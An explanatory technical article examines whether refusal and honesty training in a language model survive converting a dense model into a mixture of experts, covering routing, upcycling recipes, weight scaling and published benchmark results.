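# Does safety training survive converting a dense model into a mixture of experts?

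## Background: mixtures of experts, upcycling and safety training

Sparse upcycling turns a trained language model into a larger model of a different design, a mixture of experts, without training the larger one from scratch. Engineers keep the old model's weights (the numbers learned in training), copy some of them several times, and then train the enlarged model further. For example, a lab could start with a chat model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, copy part of its layers into eight "experts", add small networks that pick two of the eight for each token (a word or a piece of a word), and train the result on another trillion tokens of text. The question is whether the new model would still refuse to explain how to make the nerve agent.

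*Upcycling Large Language Models into Mixture of Experts* (He, Khattar and colleagues, 2024) describes an NVIDIA experiment that converted Nemotron-4 15B, a dense 15-billion-parameter model, into a mixture of experts with eight experts per layer and trained it on a trillion tokens. The upcycled model scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, compared with 65.3% for the dense model trained further on the same tokens. But Nemotron-4 15B was a base model, which only continues text, so it had no trained refusals to lose, and the comparison covered prediction loss and exam scores. Nobody appears to have published a matching before-and-after test for plain upcycling of a safety-trained model, so an answer has to come from related experiments.

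### The transformer block and the MoE layer

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. Each block updates the list of numbers that represents a token in two steps. First, attention brings in information from other tokens, such as the noun that "it" refers to. Then a feed-forward layer works on each token separately. It expands the list, usually to about four times its length, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks it back. In a dense model, every token goes through the whole of every feed-forward layer, so a bigger layer means more computation for every token.

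A mixture of experts (MoE) loosens that link. Some or all of the blocks have several feed-forward networks, the experts, where the dense model has one. A router, normally a single learned matrix, gives each expert a score for the token at hand. A softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and only the k experts with the highest weights run. This is top-k routing. Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, write the layer as:

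output(x) = Σ pᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x), summed over the k selected experts

Here x is the token's list of numbers after attention, Eᵢ(x) is expert i's output, and pᵢ(x) is the router weight of that expert. Suppose k is 2 and the router gives expert 3 a weight of 0.5, expert 7 a weight of 0.3, and the other six experts a total of 0.2. The layer then returns 0.5·E₃(x) + 0.3·E₇(x) without running the other six. The pair may differ for the next token, and for the same token in the next layer.

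Mixtures of experts (MoEs) are attractive because they add parameters with little extra computation per token. The OLMoE model has 6.9 billion parameters and uses 1.3 billion of them on any token. In a matched comparison, Muennighoff and colleagues' MoE reached the final performance of a dense model with about a third of the tokens and in about half the time. MoEs need more memory, however, because the idle experts still have to be stored. In *Slicing and Dicing*, Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026) call the design standard in large language models. Over more than 2,000 training runs, they found that quality kept rising with total size, even when a layer held 128 times as many expert parameters as any one token used. The largest open models use only a small fraction of their parameters on each token. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, runs 16 of 896 experts, according to Kimi (2026),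 and DeepSeek reports 1.6 trillion parameters for its V4-Pro, with 49 billion active.

Expert counts like 896 are possible because the experts have become narrow. Each fine-grained expert has only a fraction of the width of an ordinary feed-forward layer, and more of them run at once, so the amount of computation stays the same while the number of possible combinations grows. Choosing 2 experts from 8 allows 28 combinations. Choosing 4 from 16 experts of half the width allows 1,820, and OLMoE's 8 from 64 allows more than four billion. Muennighoff and colleagues saw benchmark gains of around 10% when going from 8 experts to 32, and only a further 1–2% when going to 64.

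Many designs also include a shared expert, which runs on every token. It is meant to hold common knowledge so that the routed experts can specialise. The largest model described in *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) has 192 routed experts per layer, eight of them active, plus one shared expert. Kimi K3 has two shared experts, according to *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a study of how to run that model efficiently. It is doubtful whether shared experts improve results. Muennighoff and colleagues measured slightly worse results with one, and Li and colleagues found level or worse results in every configuration they tried. The distinction between shared and routed experts could still matter for safety, because no routing decision can bypass a shared expert.

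Routers have a bad habit, which is to send nearly everything to a few favourites. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained without a countermeasure, the first MoE layer initially sent every token to a single expert. A second one later picked up some of the traffic and the rest stayed close to idle. The usual remedy is a load-balancing loss, a penalty that training adds to the ordinary next-token loss:

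load-balancing loss = N · Σ fᵢ · Pᵢ, summed over all N experts

In this formula, fᵢ is the fraction of a batch's tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the share of the router's probability that the expert receives. With eight experts and one expert per token, the formula gives 1 when tokens and probability are split evenly and 8 when one expert receives all of both. A common weight for the penalty is 0.01. The penalty depends only on token counts and router probabilities, so it applies in the same way to harmful and harmless requests.

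### The upcycling recipe and what it saves

Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Upcycling*, set out the basic procedure:

1. Take a trained dense model and copy its feed-forward layer into each expert of the new MoE layer, so that all the experts in that layer start out identical.
2. Copy everything else across unchanged: attention, normalisation, the embedding and output layers, and any feed-forward layers that are to stay dense.
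3. Add a router with random weights, since the dense model has none to copy.
4. Continue training, with the batch size and learning-rate schedule of the original run.

In their standard setup, they converted half of the feed-forward layers and gave each new layer 32 experts. The copies diverge during step 4 because the router sends them different tokens, so each receives different updates. Changing the structure can reduce quality somewhat at first, and the further training has to recover that loss.

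Upcycling makes use of the compute already spent on training the dense model. Komatsuzaki and colleagues upcycled T5 text models and Vision Transformer image models, and the results clearly beat their dense counterparts on standard language and image tests after further training that used about 50% of the original pretraining compute. One upcycled image model needed 13% extra training time to gain a percentage point on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, while the dense version needed 58% extra for the same gain. A language MoE trained from scratch needed about 120% of the dense model's original compute budget to catch up with the upcycled one.

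That last figure has not held up everywhere. Muennighoff and colleagues upcycled a one-billion-parameter model that had seen 2 trillion tokens, and a from-scratch MoE caught up after about 500 billion, or 25% of the dense budget. They point out that the two experiments used different routing methods and different kinds of transformer, and that their dense model had trained for far longer than its size would normally call for. Liew, Kato and Takase (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, give the third explanation a mathematical form. They fitted the loss of an upcycled model as:

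L = A · D₁^(−α₁) · D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

D₁ is the number of tokens the dense model trained on, D₂ is the number after upcycling, and the other letters are fitted constants, with all three α's positive. A larger D₁ lowers the starting loss, but it also shrinks the exponent on D₂, so each further token brings less improvement. Liew and colleagues suggest that copies of a very well-trained layer are already close to an optimum, which makes it harder for training to differentiate them. Upcycling therefore helps most when the extra training is short, and beyond some budget, training an MoE from scratch is more efficient.

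Recent dense models tend to sit at the less favourable end of this law because they have trained on so much text. The K2 Team's 32-billion-parameter model, for example, trained on 22 trillion tokens. Upcycling is still used, however. Nemotron-4 15B had already seen 8 trillion tokens, and after one trillion more, the upcycled version still did better than the dense one (He et al. did not train a from-scratch MoE of that size for comparison). *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) documents support for the method in NVIDIA's training library. *Marco-MoE* (2026) builds multilingual models by slicing a dense feed-forward layer into fine-grained experts, and *SPRI* (2026) proposes initialising the experts from different components of the dense weights so that they do not all start out the same.

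### What safety training consists of

A base model has only learned to continue text and does not reliably refuse harmful requests. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually through some combination of three stages. Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token training on example conversations; for safety, the examples pair harmful requests with refusals. Preference training uses two answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scorer rates them, and the updates make highly rated answers more likely. Safety training is the part of these stages that teaches honesty, refusal of harmful requests and related behaviour. It is seldom a separate step that a lab could rerun on its own.

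Post-training can be very small compared with pretraining. OLMoE was pretrained on 5.1 trillion tokens, then fine-tuned on about 608,000 examples and preference-trained on another 60,800. Its score on XSTest, a benchmark that mixes unsafe prompts with safe ones that merely look unsafe, rose from 59.7 to 84.1 after fine-tuning and slipped to 82.6 after preference training. Even at a thousand tokens per example, OLMoE's post-training would total less than a billion tokens, under a thousandth of the trillion in the opening case. The gap is much smaller in newer recipes. The K2 Team used 330 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning for its largest model, although most of them teach skills such as coding and tool use.

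The MoE design itself does not seem to rule out safe behaviour. The K2 Team trained a 32-billion-parameter dense model and a 36-billion-parameter MoE on the same pretraining text, then post-trained each. On a suite of 88 chat safety tasks, the dense model averaged 0.885 and the MoE 0.895. Both models had their final architecture before post-training began, whereas upcycling a finished chat model changes the architecture after post-training.

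### Measuring refusal, over-refusal and honesty

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) sorts every answer into refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. These groups give two rates. The harmfulness score is the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer (the paper calls this the harmful compliance rate, and many others call it the attack success rate). The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.

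Another language model normally does the sorting, because keyword searches miss half-refusals and answers that open with a warning and then comply. The K2 Team instructs its judge to first identify what harmful content an answer contains, and only then compare it with the request. Al Hasan and Biswas used two judges from different model families, which agreed closely on over-refusal but much less on harmful compliance. A before-and-after comparison that used a different judge on each side would therefore be of little use.

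A model can also score low on harmfulness because it is incompetent. The smallest K2-Horizon model, with 0.9 billion parameters, stayed below the threshold of usable help on 90% of malicious web-browsing tasks, compared with 65% for the largest. The K2 Team suspects that this was partly because the small model failed to operate the browser. A freshly converted model whose general quality has dropped could look safe for the same reason, so researchers should report a capability score alongside the harmfulness score.

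Honesty is harder to measure. Common tests measure either how many factual questions a model answers correctly or whether it abandons a correct view when the user disagrees (sycophancy). Accuracy depends on knowledge as well as honesty. One of the K2 Team's "truthfulness" tests covers public figures in the United Arab Emirates, and the team itself discusses the results as regional knowledge. Training on another trillion tokens of text could easily raise a score like that without making the model more honest.

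### Why each behaviour needs its own answer

These behaviours do not all rise and fall together. Across the 21 models that Al Hasan and Biswas audited, over-refusal and harmful compliance had almost no correlation (−0.032).

On OR-Bench, a benchmark that mainly tests harmless prompts that look unsafe, Llama-3-8B refused about 11% of the harmless requests and gave unsafe answers to only 0.3% of the harmful ones. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused almost no harmless requests but gave unsafe answers to nearly 30% of the harmful ones. For Qwen-2.5-7B, both rates were under 1%. Airavata-7B refused two in five harmless requests and still answered more than a tenth of the harmful ones. These are different models from different developers, so a lack of correlation between the two rates across them does not show how the rates change when one model is modified.

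Successive versions from a single developer come a little closer to that. The K2 Team ran its chat suite on the largest K2-Horizon model and on its predecessor, K2-V2, and both averaged 0.901. But the individual scores changed between K2-V2 and K2-Horizon. Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request) fell from 0.967 to 0.918, while the score for answering harmless prompts rose from 0.637 to 0.800, and truthfulness and resistance to sycophancy improved. An upcycled model could likewise match its dense parent's average while being easier to jailbreak.

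Even refusal varies with the setting. The same K2-Horizon model scored 0.976 on refusing plainly harmful requests in chat. When it worked as an agent with a browser, files and a command line, it fully refused 58.2% of direct malicious requests. When the harmful instruction was in a web page or file the model encountered during a legitimate task, it fully refused one time in 40.

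## Which model gets converted: before or after safety training

Safety training has to survive the conversion only if the lab converts a model that already has it. A lab can convert a base model, train the resulting MoE on more text and then teach it to refuse harmful requests. That MoE has no earlier safety training to lose, so its safety depends on this final post-training. If the lab instead converts a finished chat model, as in the nerve-agent example, the copied weights already produce refusals, and further training can wear those refusals away.

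Most of the upcycled models that labs have released and documented seem to come from base models. Conversions of post-trained models are easier to find in research papers, such as *UpSafe°C* (2025), which describes adding "safety experts" to three layers of an existing model.

### Marco-MoE, from base model to assistant

*Marco-MoE* gives an unusually complete account of converting a base model. An Alibaba team converted Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a dense model with 0.6 billion parameters, into two MoEs. Marco-Nano has 8 billion parameters and uses 0.6 billion of them on each token, while Marco-Mini has 17.3 billion and uses 0.86 billion. The team then trained both on about 5.1 trillion tokens of text before starting post-training.

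In post-training, the team first ran supervised fine-tuning for about 4,000 steps of 512 examples each, or roughly two million examples, which took a day on 64 GPUs. It then used on-policy distillation, in which the new model writes answers, a stronger "teacher" model supplies its probabilities for each token of those answers, and training moves the new model's probabilities towards the teacher's. The teachers were two larger Qwen chat models, used one after the other.

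It is hard to tell how much of this was safety training. Most of the fine-tuning examples came from Dolci-Instruct, a general dataset first used for the Olmo 3 chat models, and the team added material on science, translation and regional culture. In distillation, 10% of the prompts were labeled "alignment", which the team used to mean human preferences and conversational skill. Neither step had a separate safety category. The general datasets may still contain refusals, and a teacher model that refuses harmful requests can pass that behavior on, but only if the distillation prompts include such requests.

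*Marco-MoE* reports 28 scores for the finished assistants, on academic knowledge, mathematics, translation and regional culture. None measures refusal, over-refusal or honesty, so it is unknown how the assistants respond to harmful requests, such as one for a nerve agent. The conversion clearly produced a capable model, as Marco-Mini averaged 75.5 on the English tests, compared with 73.3 for the dense Qwen3-4B.

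### What other upcycled models started from

In March 2024, Qwen, Alibaba's main language-model team, announced Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which it had made from Qwen-1.8B by splitting the feed-forward layers into experts and adding some randomness. Qwen published no safety results with the announcement, but Muennighoff and colleagues later tested the model on the safety benchmark XSTest. The base MoE scored 73.4 and its chat version scored 85.6, the same as DeepSeek's 16-billion-parameter MoE chat model. Muennighoff and colleagues did not test a chat version of Qwen-1.8B, so their results don't show whether the MoE is more or less safe than a dense model from the same family.

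The same company's next upcycled model was much larger. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2 Technical Report*, describe making Qwen2-57B-A14B from Qwen2-7B, which had already trained on 7 trillion tokens, and training the new model on another 4.5 trillion. Its safety training came after the conversion, as part of the supervised fine-tuning and preference training that every model in the series went through. The post-training data also covered coding, mathematics and role-play.

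Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-MoE*, started from an in-house version of Skywork-13B trained on 5.2 trillion tokens, 2 trillion more than the public version. They tested the resulting MoE on exams, mathematics and coding, but not on safety.

More recently, Kakao (2025) announced an MoE upcycled from its 3-billion-parameter Kanana-Nano-1.5-3B. The model card for the MoE, *Kanana-1.5-15.7B-A3B*, lists separate benchmark results for a base version and describes post-training by on-policy distillation and then reinforcement learning. This fits the pattern of converting first and post-training afterwards, although the dense model's name leaves some doubt about which version Kakao converted.

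| Upcycled model | Dense starting model | Total / active parameters | Training after conversion | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | Qwen-1.8B | 14.3B / 2.7B | Further pretraining, then a chat version | Qwen |
| Qwen2-57B-A14B | Qwen2-7B | 57B / 14B | 4.5T tokens, fine-tuning, preference training | Yang and colleagues |
| Skywork-MoE | Skywork-13B (in-house) | 146B / 22B | Several stages of pretraining | Wei and colleagues |
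| Kanana-1.5-15.7B-A3B | Kanana-Nano-1.5-3B | 15.7B / about 3B | Distillation, reinforcement learning | Kakao |
| Marco-Nano | Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 8B / 0.6B | 5.1T tokens, fine-tuning, distillation | *Marco-MoE* |
| Marco-Mini | Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 17.3B / 0.86B | 5.1T tokens, fine-tuning, distillation | *Marco-MoE* |

The list is not complete. Muennighoff and colleagues also name MiniCPM as an upcycled model, but say its developers shared little about the configuration. It is less certain that Mistral AI's Mixtral 8x7B was upcycled. *Marco-MoE* cites it as an example of sparse upcycling, and Yang and colleagues describe it as a transition from the dense Mistral-7B, but Muennighoff and colleagues write only that it "reportedly" used the method. None of these accounts comes from Mistral.

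### Why labs convert base models, or decide not to upcycle

The amount of training after conversion is probably the main reason to leave post-training until last. After its conversion, Marco was pretrained on 5.1 trillion tokens of mostly ordinary text. That is about 300 times as long as its supervised fine-tuning, which used at most 17 billion tokens, given a maximum of 8,192 per example. If the team had started from a chat model, it would have had to expect the pretraining to change that model's behaviour, and would probably have repeated the post-training anyway.

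Cost determines whether upcycling makes sense in the first place. Wei and colleagues trained a dense model with 0.3 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, then compared MoEs upcycled from it with MoEs trained from scratch. With 100 billion tokens of MoE training, a from-scratch model did about as well as the better of two upcycled ones. With 300 billion, it beat all of them. They drew a rule of thumb from this, in which C stands for the cost of training:

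- If C(MoE) is much smaller than C(dense), upcycle.
- If C(MoE) is at least twice C(dense), train from scratch.

The rule assumes the dense model has already been trained. Wei and colleagues considered training a dense model solely to upcycle it generally a poor use of resources.

OLMoE was trained from scratch rather than converted from a dense model. Muennighoff and colleagues planned to train for about 5 trillion tokens, or 250% of the compute used for their dense OLMo-1B. In their trial run, a from-scratch MoE caught up with a converted one after only 25%. Adding noise to the copied weights to help the experts diverge did not improve the result.

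Their second reason was that an upcycled model has to keep some of its parent's design choices. OLMo-1B lacked QK-Norm, a normalisation step inside attention that keeps numbers from growing too large, and it used a type of random initialisation that made long training runs less stable. A team might be able to add QK-Norm later, but it cannot change how a finished model was initialised. Muennighoff and colleagues therefore trained OLMoE from scratch. None of the reasons they gave concerned safety, but the decision means that OLMoE has no dense parent whose refusals it could have lost.

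### Mixed cases

The distinction between a base model and a post-trained one is less clear now that developers put instruction data into pretraining. Yang and colleagues did this for Qwen2. In the Marco team's pretraining, a general instruction dataset made up 6% of the first 2.4 trillion tokens (about 144 billion), and a translated version made up a quarter of the last 500 billion. Each amount is several times larger than the entire later fine-tuning stage.

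If such data include refusals, then a "base" model may already refuse some requests when a lab converts it. Muennighoff and colleagues ran six base models on XSTest, and the scores ranged from 59.7 (OLMoE) to 80.8 (the dense OLMo-7B). XSTest gives one score for safe and unsafe prompts together, so the scores can't be used to work out how often each model refused. A lab would have to test its base model on harmful requests before the conversion to find out whether the model has any safety behaviour to lose.

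Some methods convert the model partway through post-training. In *Upcycling Instruction Tuning from Dense to Mixture-of-Experts via Parameter Merging*, Hui, Zhang and colleagues first instruction-tune a dense model, saving several checkpoints along the way. They argue that these checkpoints are naturally suited to become different experts. If the instruction data included refusals, some experts would then have had more training on them than others, depending on when each checkpoint was saved.

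Hobbyists are the most likely to convert finished chat models. The conversion takes only a short Python script, and several are public. A script written for a base model will usually run on the chat version too because the layers have the same shapes. The open-source tool mergekit can also combine several fine-tuned chat models into one MoE, and people have published many such merges, often without any further training. These models rarely come with safety tests. Unlike a lab's upcycling run, a merge without further training avoids the trillion extra tokens that can weaken safety training, but it also gets no training that could repair any damage from the merge.

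### What can go wrong when safety training comes last

A lab that converts a base model has no trained refusals to lose, but it still has to make its post-training work on a new architecture. Qwen's results suggest that a recipe that worked on the dense model may not carry over perfectly. Its upcycled base model was roughly level with the dense Qwen1.5-7B on English knowledge (62.5 against 61.0 on MMLU) and mathematics (61.5 against 62.5 on GSM8K). After chat training, however, the MoE scored 7.17 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, and the dense model scored 7.60. Qwen said that it would work on better fine-tuning strategies for MoE models. The gap could have other causes, and MT-Bench does not measure safety.

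One possible cause is that each expert trains on only part of the data. Marco-Mini runs 8 of its 256 experts on each token, so an average expert processes one token in 32. If a lab fine-tunes such a model on 1,000 refusals, the average expert in each layer trains on about 31 refusals' worth of tokens, whereas the whole feed-forward layer in a dense model trains on all 1,000. The router also spreads tokens unevenly, so some experts may get almost none.

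Spreading the training examples across experts may matter less than the arithmetic suggests. Wei and colleagues studied this dilution in pretraining with a small MoE that had 32 experts, two of them active. They expected that the experts might need a lower learning rate because each one learns from a smaller, noisier batch, but the models differed only slightly once all the learning rates had been reduced to zero at the end of training. Attention layers also learn from every example, regardless of routing. The K2 Team's dense model and MoE had nearly equal average safety scores. Neither MoE was upcycled, however, and a pretraining run of 300 billion tokens gives rarely selected experts far more chances to learn than a few thousand refusals do.

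The choice of post-training data seems to matter at least as much as the architecture. In Muennighoff and colleagues' tests, supervised fine-tuning raised OLMoE's XSTest score by 24 points. For JetMoE, another small MoE, the base model scored 68.2 and the fine-tuned version 55.6. The two models were fine-tuned on different data. A lab therefore cannot assume that post-training has made a model safe.

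A different mistake is to cite a dense model's safety results for an MoE in the same family. Yang and colleagues tested how often Qwen2-72B, the largest dense Qwen2 model, gave harmful answers to prompts chosen for their potential to jailbreak it. The rates were 0% for illegal activity, 2.4% for fraud, 2.5% for privacy violations and 22.9% for pornography. These are good results next to the other models in the comparison, and slightly better than GPT-4's in three of the four categories. But the Qwen2 report has no such figures for the 57-billion-parameter MoE, or for the 7-billion-parameter model it was converted from. Someone who read that "Qwen2" had passed a safety evaluation could easily deploy the MoE on the strength of another model's results.

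Recipe transfer could be tested directly with checkpoints that are already public. *Drop-Upcycling*, which presents a method that re-initialises part of each copied expert, released the checkpoints from its experiments. At the 1.5-billion-parameter scale, they include the dense model, an MoE trained from scratch and MoEs upcycled in several ways. Anyone could give all of them the same safety training and compare their scores for harmfulness, over-refusal and capability.

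## Copying the weights: does the converted model behave the same at first?

A lab can convert a finished chat model into an MoE that refuses exactly the same requests as before. The conversion is function-preserving if every expert in a layer is an exact copy of the old feed-forward layer and the router weights of the selected experts add up to one. Many recipes break at least one of these conditions, sometimes on purpose.

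### Why exact copies keep every refusal

An MoE layer returns the sum of pᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x) over the selected experts. If every expert is a copy of the dense feed-forward layer, then Eᵢ(x) = FFN(x) for all of them, and the common factor comes out of the sum:

output(x) = Σ pᵢ(x) · FFN(x) = FFN(x) · Σ pᵢ(x)

When the mixing weights for the chosen experts add up to one, the layer returns FFN(x), just as the dense layer did. The output is the same whichever experts the router picks, so even a router with random parameters doesn't change it. Liew and colleagues call this function preservation.

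The first MoE layer outputs the same numbers as the dense layer did, so the next block receives the same input and returns the same output. This repeats through every layer, and the model ends up giving every possible next token the same probability as before. Since a refusal is a sequence of tokens, if the dense model refused the nerve-agent request 99% of the time, the MoE will too, apart from tiny rounding differences. It will also keep the dense model's over-refusals and its vulnerability to jailbreaks.

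### Router weights that add up to less than one

Many routers apply the softmax to all the experts' scores and then select the top k. Suppose a layer has 8 experts, 2 of them active, and a new router that scores them all about equally. Each expert gets a weight of about 1/8, so the two selected weights add up to about 1/4, and the layer returns about a quarter of its original output. If the router instead selects two experts first and then applies the softmax to only those two scores, each gets a weight of about 1/2 and the layer returns its original output.

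A transformer keeps a vector for each token, and the attention and feed-forward layers both add their outputs to it. Returning a quarter of the feed-forward output shrinks that contribution but leaves the attention contribution unchanged, so later layers receive mixtures that did not occur in training. This happens at every converted layer.

He and colleagues consistently got better results from upcycling when they applied the softmax before selecting experts, although selecting first seems the obvious choice and Mixtral does it. They suspect that applying the softmax first keeps information about the size of the router's scores, which is lost when the selected weights always add up to one. Selecting first also fails when only one expert is active, because the softmax of a single score is always 1 and the router cannot learn from it. They therefore kept the softmax first and corrected the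 scale elsewhere.

Komatsuzaki and colleagues tried dividing the selected weights by their sum, so that weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, for example, become 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17. This helped their image models but slightly hurt their language models, which averaged 78.8 on the SuperGLUE tests with it and 79.3 without it. They left it out of the language models, so those models did not start out exactly equivalent to the dense models they were converted from.

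### Cutting the layer into fine-grained experts

Fine-grained experts make the problem harder because each one is only a slice of the dense layer. He et al. describe such designs with three numbers. E is the ratio of the MoE layer's parameter count to the dense layer's, G is the number of slices, and T is the number of experts active per token. All three are 8 in their main fine-grained design. They cut the layer into 8 slices and copy each slice 8 times, which gives 64 experts, and 8 of these run on each token.

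The outputs of the 8 different slices add up to the output of the whole dense layer, so each token must pass through exactly one copy of each slice. A router that chose 8 of the 64 experts at random would get a complete set only about once in 264 tries (8⁸ out of 4.4 billion combinations). Otherwise, some slices would count twice or more and others would be missing. When He and colleagues tried this naive approach, the loss was very high and did not return to the original level.

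Virtual-group initialisation solves this by repeating the router's weights. The eight copies of the first slice get eight different sets of router weights, and the copies of every other slice get the same eight sets. For any token, the highest score therefore occurs eight times, once for each slice, so top-8 routing selects one complete layer.

The scale is still wrong. With a uniform router and the softmax first, each expert has a weight of 1/(E·G), or 1/64. The T selected slices add up to T/G dense layers, which here is one. Multiplying the two gives:

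output(x) = T/(E·G²) · FFN(x) = 8/(8·64) · FFN(x) = FFN(x)/64

For 8 full-width experts with 2 active, the same formula gives 2/8, the same quarter as before. Selecting experts first would not be enough for the sliced design. The eight weights would add up to one, but each slice needs its own weight of one, so the layer would return an eighth of its original output.

He and colleagues compensate by enlarging the weights inside each expert. Nemotron-4 15B uses squared ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero and squares positive ones:

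FFN(x) = W₂ · relu(W₁x)²

With squared ReLU, multiplying both matrices by c multiplies the squared part by exactly c² and the output by exactly c³. To make the output 64 times larger, c has to be 4, the cube root of 64. When He and colleagues tried factors of 2, 2.5 and 4 on their smaller 2-billion-parameter model, 4 also worked best.

Most recent models use SwiGLU instead, which has three matrices:

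FFN(x) = W_down · (swish(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x), where swish(z) = z · sigmoid(z)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists number by number. Multiplying both W_up and W_down by 4 makes the output exactly 16 times larger. The gate should supply the remaining factor of 4, but swish(4z) does not equal 4 · swish(z), because the sigmoid changes as well. At z = 1, the gate gives 3.93 instead of 2.92, about a third too much. At z = −1, it gives −0.07 instead of −1.08, so that part of the signal almost disappears. The error is small only when z is very close to zero or far from it.

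For the smaller Nemotron model, which used SwiGLU, He and colleagues report that equal scaling works "just as well", judging by the loss after training. *Marco-MoE* uses the same cube-root rule with SwiGLU. For Marco-Nano, whose slices are an eighth as wide as the dense layer, the factor is 2. In a test run, the scaling reduced sudden spikes in the loss but left the final loss about the same.

Leaving the SwiGLU gate alone and multiplying W_down by 64 is an exact alternative. However, He and colleagues found that putting the whole correction into the last matrix worked worse than spreading it out, and that multiplying the layer's output by a constant did not work well either. They wanted the model that would train best. A lab that wants to keep refusals intact might prefer the exact version and accept a slightly worse loss.

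This assumes that the router gives every expert the same weight. In He and colleagues' small example, with four half-width experts, the two selected experts have weights of 0.3 each, while the formula assumes 0.25. After the correction, the layer's output would be 20% too large. Any error from this assumption makes the output too large, because the router selects the experts with the highest weights.

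It can also be much larger. Komatsuzaki and colleagues drew their router's weights at random with a standard deviation of 0.02. In a model that represents each token by 2,048 numbers of typical size 1, the router's scores would then have a standard deviation of about 0.9. The top two of eight experts would hold roughly half of the total weight, so a correction designed for a quarter of the total would double the layer's output. *Marco-MoE* avoids this by setting all router weights to zero, which gives every expert exactly the same weight. However, the choice of experts then depends on how the software breaks ties.

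*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* says that NVIDIA's current training library supports virtual groups and weight scaling with the softmax first. It also says that the MoE's output matches the dense model's at the start of training, but with a random router the match is only approximate.

### Why builders make the experts unequal

Copying the experts exactly helps preserve refusals but makes the model harder to train. If changing the router has no effect on the output, the next-token loss provides no signal for choosing between experts, so at the first step the router learns only from the load-balancing penalty. The experts begin to differ only because they receive different tokens. In *Drop-Upcycling*, a model made from plain copies ended up sending most tokens to two experts in each layer when the load-balancing penalty was applied across the whole model.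 When the penalty was applied to each layer separately, the tokens were spread nearly evenly, but the experts showed little sign of specialising in particular kinds of text.

Builders therefore often make the copies different from the start. The simplest way is to add random noise to some of the weights. Drop-Upcycling goes further and replaces some weights entirely. For each expert separately, it randomly picks a fraction r of the feed-forward layer's hidden units, which are the numbers computed between the layer's first and last matrices. It then replaces all the weights going into and out of those units with random numbers that have the same mean and spread as the old weights. The other units keep their original weights.

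With r = 0.5 and two active experts of equal weight, about a quarter of the original hidden units survive in both experts and contribute at full strength. About half survive in only one expert and contribute at half strength, and the remaining quarter are lost. The new random units also add noise, so the converted model cannot behave exactly like its parent.

It does learn better, at least in those experiments. The team converted a dense model with 1.5 billion parameters in several ways, trained each MoE on 500 billion tokens and averaged the scores on 12 Japanese and English tests:

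| Starting point for the experts | Average score |
|---|---|
| All weights random, including attention | 34.5 |
| Plain copies | 37.4 |
| Copies with noise added to half the weights | 39.1 |
| Half of each expert replaced (r = 0.5) | 40.3 |
| All of each expert replaced (r = 1.0) | 38.9 |

The model in the last row is the most worrying for safety. It kept the dense model's attention and embedding weights but none of its feed-forward weights, and it still did better than the model made from plain copies. A conversion can therefore discard a large part of what the dense model learned and still produce good test scores. The 12 tests covered question answering, translation, summarisation, reading and reasoning, but not refusal.

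Other teams have not found the same benefit. Komatsuzaki and colleagues found that a little noise had almost no effect and a lot hurt performance. He and colleagues re-initialised 50% of the expert weights in their 2-billion-parameter model and saw no improvement, though they found that a high learning rate also helped the experts to diversify. It isn't clear why the results differ, but it may be because Drop-Upcycling replaces whole hidden units and leaves the others intact, while replacing the same share of weights at random would damage nearly every unit.

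One compromise is to randomize some of the weights in the routed experts and keep a shared expert as an unchanged copy of the dense layer. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) describes a conversion of this kind, in which each weight in the routed experts has a 55% chance of being replaced by a random number. The shared expert still performs the original computation for every token, but the routed experts add their partly random output to its result.

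### How far the converted model starts from the original

Even an unchanged shared expert can make the layer's output too large, because it adds a full copy of the dense layer's output to whatever the routed experts contribute. *SpikingBrain* (2025), which converts a Qwen2.5-7B base model, calculates that a layer with S shared experts and k of N routed experts active returns S + k/N times the dense output. This assumes a uniform router that applies the softmax before selecting experts. Its larger model has one shared expert and one active expert out of 16, so the layer would return 1.06 times the dense output. To compensate, the team multiplies the expert weights by 0.98, again using a cube root. If the router instead selects experts before applying the softmax, the routed weights add up to one and the layer returns twice the dense output.

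That doubling probably explains a surprising result in *SPRI*, one of the few papers to report how much converted models differ from their parents. The team trained Qwen3-ASR-0.6B, a speech-recognition model, to translate English speech into 15 languages. They then converted every fourth layer of the part that writes text, giving each one eight routed experts, two of them active, and a shared copy of the dense layer. They measured the KL divergence between each converted model's next-token probabilities and those of the original dense model.

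| Model | KL divergence from the original | Difference between experts | Translation score (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model, fine-tuned | 0 | – | 19.66 |
| Plain copying | 1.64 | 0.01% | 17.19 |
| Copying with noise | 1.64 | 2% | 18.36 |
| Drop-Upcycling | 4.93 | 99.99% | 18.85 |
| SPRI | 0.12 | 88.02% | 22.24 |

When divergence is measured from the dense model's side, a value of 1.64 means that a token the dense model would typically write keeps only about a fifth of its probability in the converted model. At 4.93, it keeps less than 1%. Shifts this large could easily change whether an answer begins with a refusal.

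Plain copying should give a divergence of zero if the conversion is function-preserving. But SPRI's router selects experts first, and its layer formula then adds the shared expert at full strength, so plain copying would double the feed-forward output in 7 of the 28 layers. The paper does not give this explanation, but it follows from the formula and would also explain why adding noise made no visible difference to the divergence.

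SPRI's own method avoids the doubling. It breaks the dense layer's last matrix into components, gives different components to different experts, and scales them down to a thousandth of the original matrix's size. The layer therefore starts as the unchanged shared expert plus a very small correction.

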